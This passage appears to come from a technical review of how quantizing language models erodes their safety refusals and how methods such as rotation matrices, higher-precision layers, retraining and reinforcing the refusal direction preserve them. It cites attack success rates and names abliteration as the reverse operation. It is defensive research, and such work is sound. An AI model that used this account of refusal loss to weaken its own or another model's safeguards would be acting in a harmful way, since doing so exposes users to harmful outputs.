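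Rank could still explain some of the differences between models. A fair test would need models that refuse by similar margins and have similar outliers. It would also need many different rounding errors per model, because any single one may happen to push the model towards refusal or away from it.

### Protecting refusal while rounding

Existing methods for preserving safety reduce the harmful part of the error or correct for it afterwards. Wee and colleagues multiply the weights by a matrix T and the activations by its inverse before rounding:

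WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

This leaves the exact product unchanged but alters the rounding error. T is chosen to keep the rounded model's predictions close to the chat model's and away from the base model's. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best ordinary method and 62.6% before rounding. On Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best ordinary method was only 0.3 points. SafetyBench measures accuracy on safety questions, so these results don't show how often the rounded models still refuse harmful requests.

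Protecting the most sensitive parts can work well when the damage is concentrated. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, keeping the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B's cache at 16 bits reduced the loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%, using about 7% more cache memory. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects individual weights, and the protected models often resisted harmful instructions better than the originals. But its main setting keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, so if the rest use 4 bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, and most of the memory saved by using 4 bits throughout is lost.

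*Q-resafe* (2025) instead retrains the weights most important for safety after rounding. Attack success was 1.6% with this repair and 42.2% without it. Chhabra and Khalili repaired pruned models by strengthening what one layer writes along the original refusal direction r:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

This is abliteration with the sign reversed and a small α. It lowered most attack success rates, by up to 41% in relative terms, with little effect on general accuracy. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) gave more bits to the three layers that mattered most for refusal and fewer to the six that mattered least, but did not test whether this preserved refusals.
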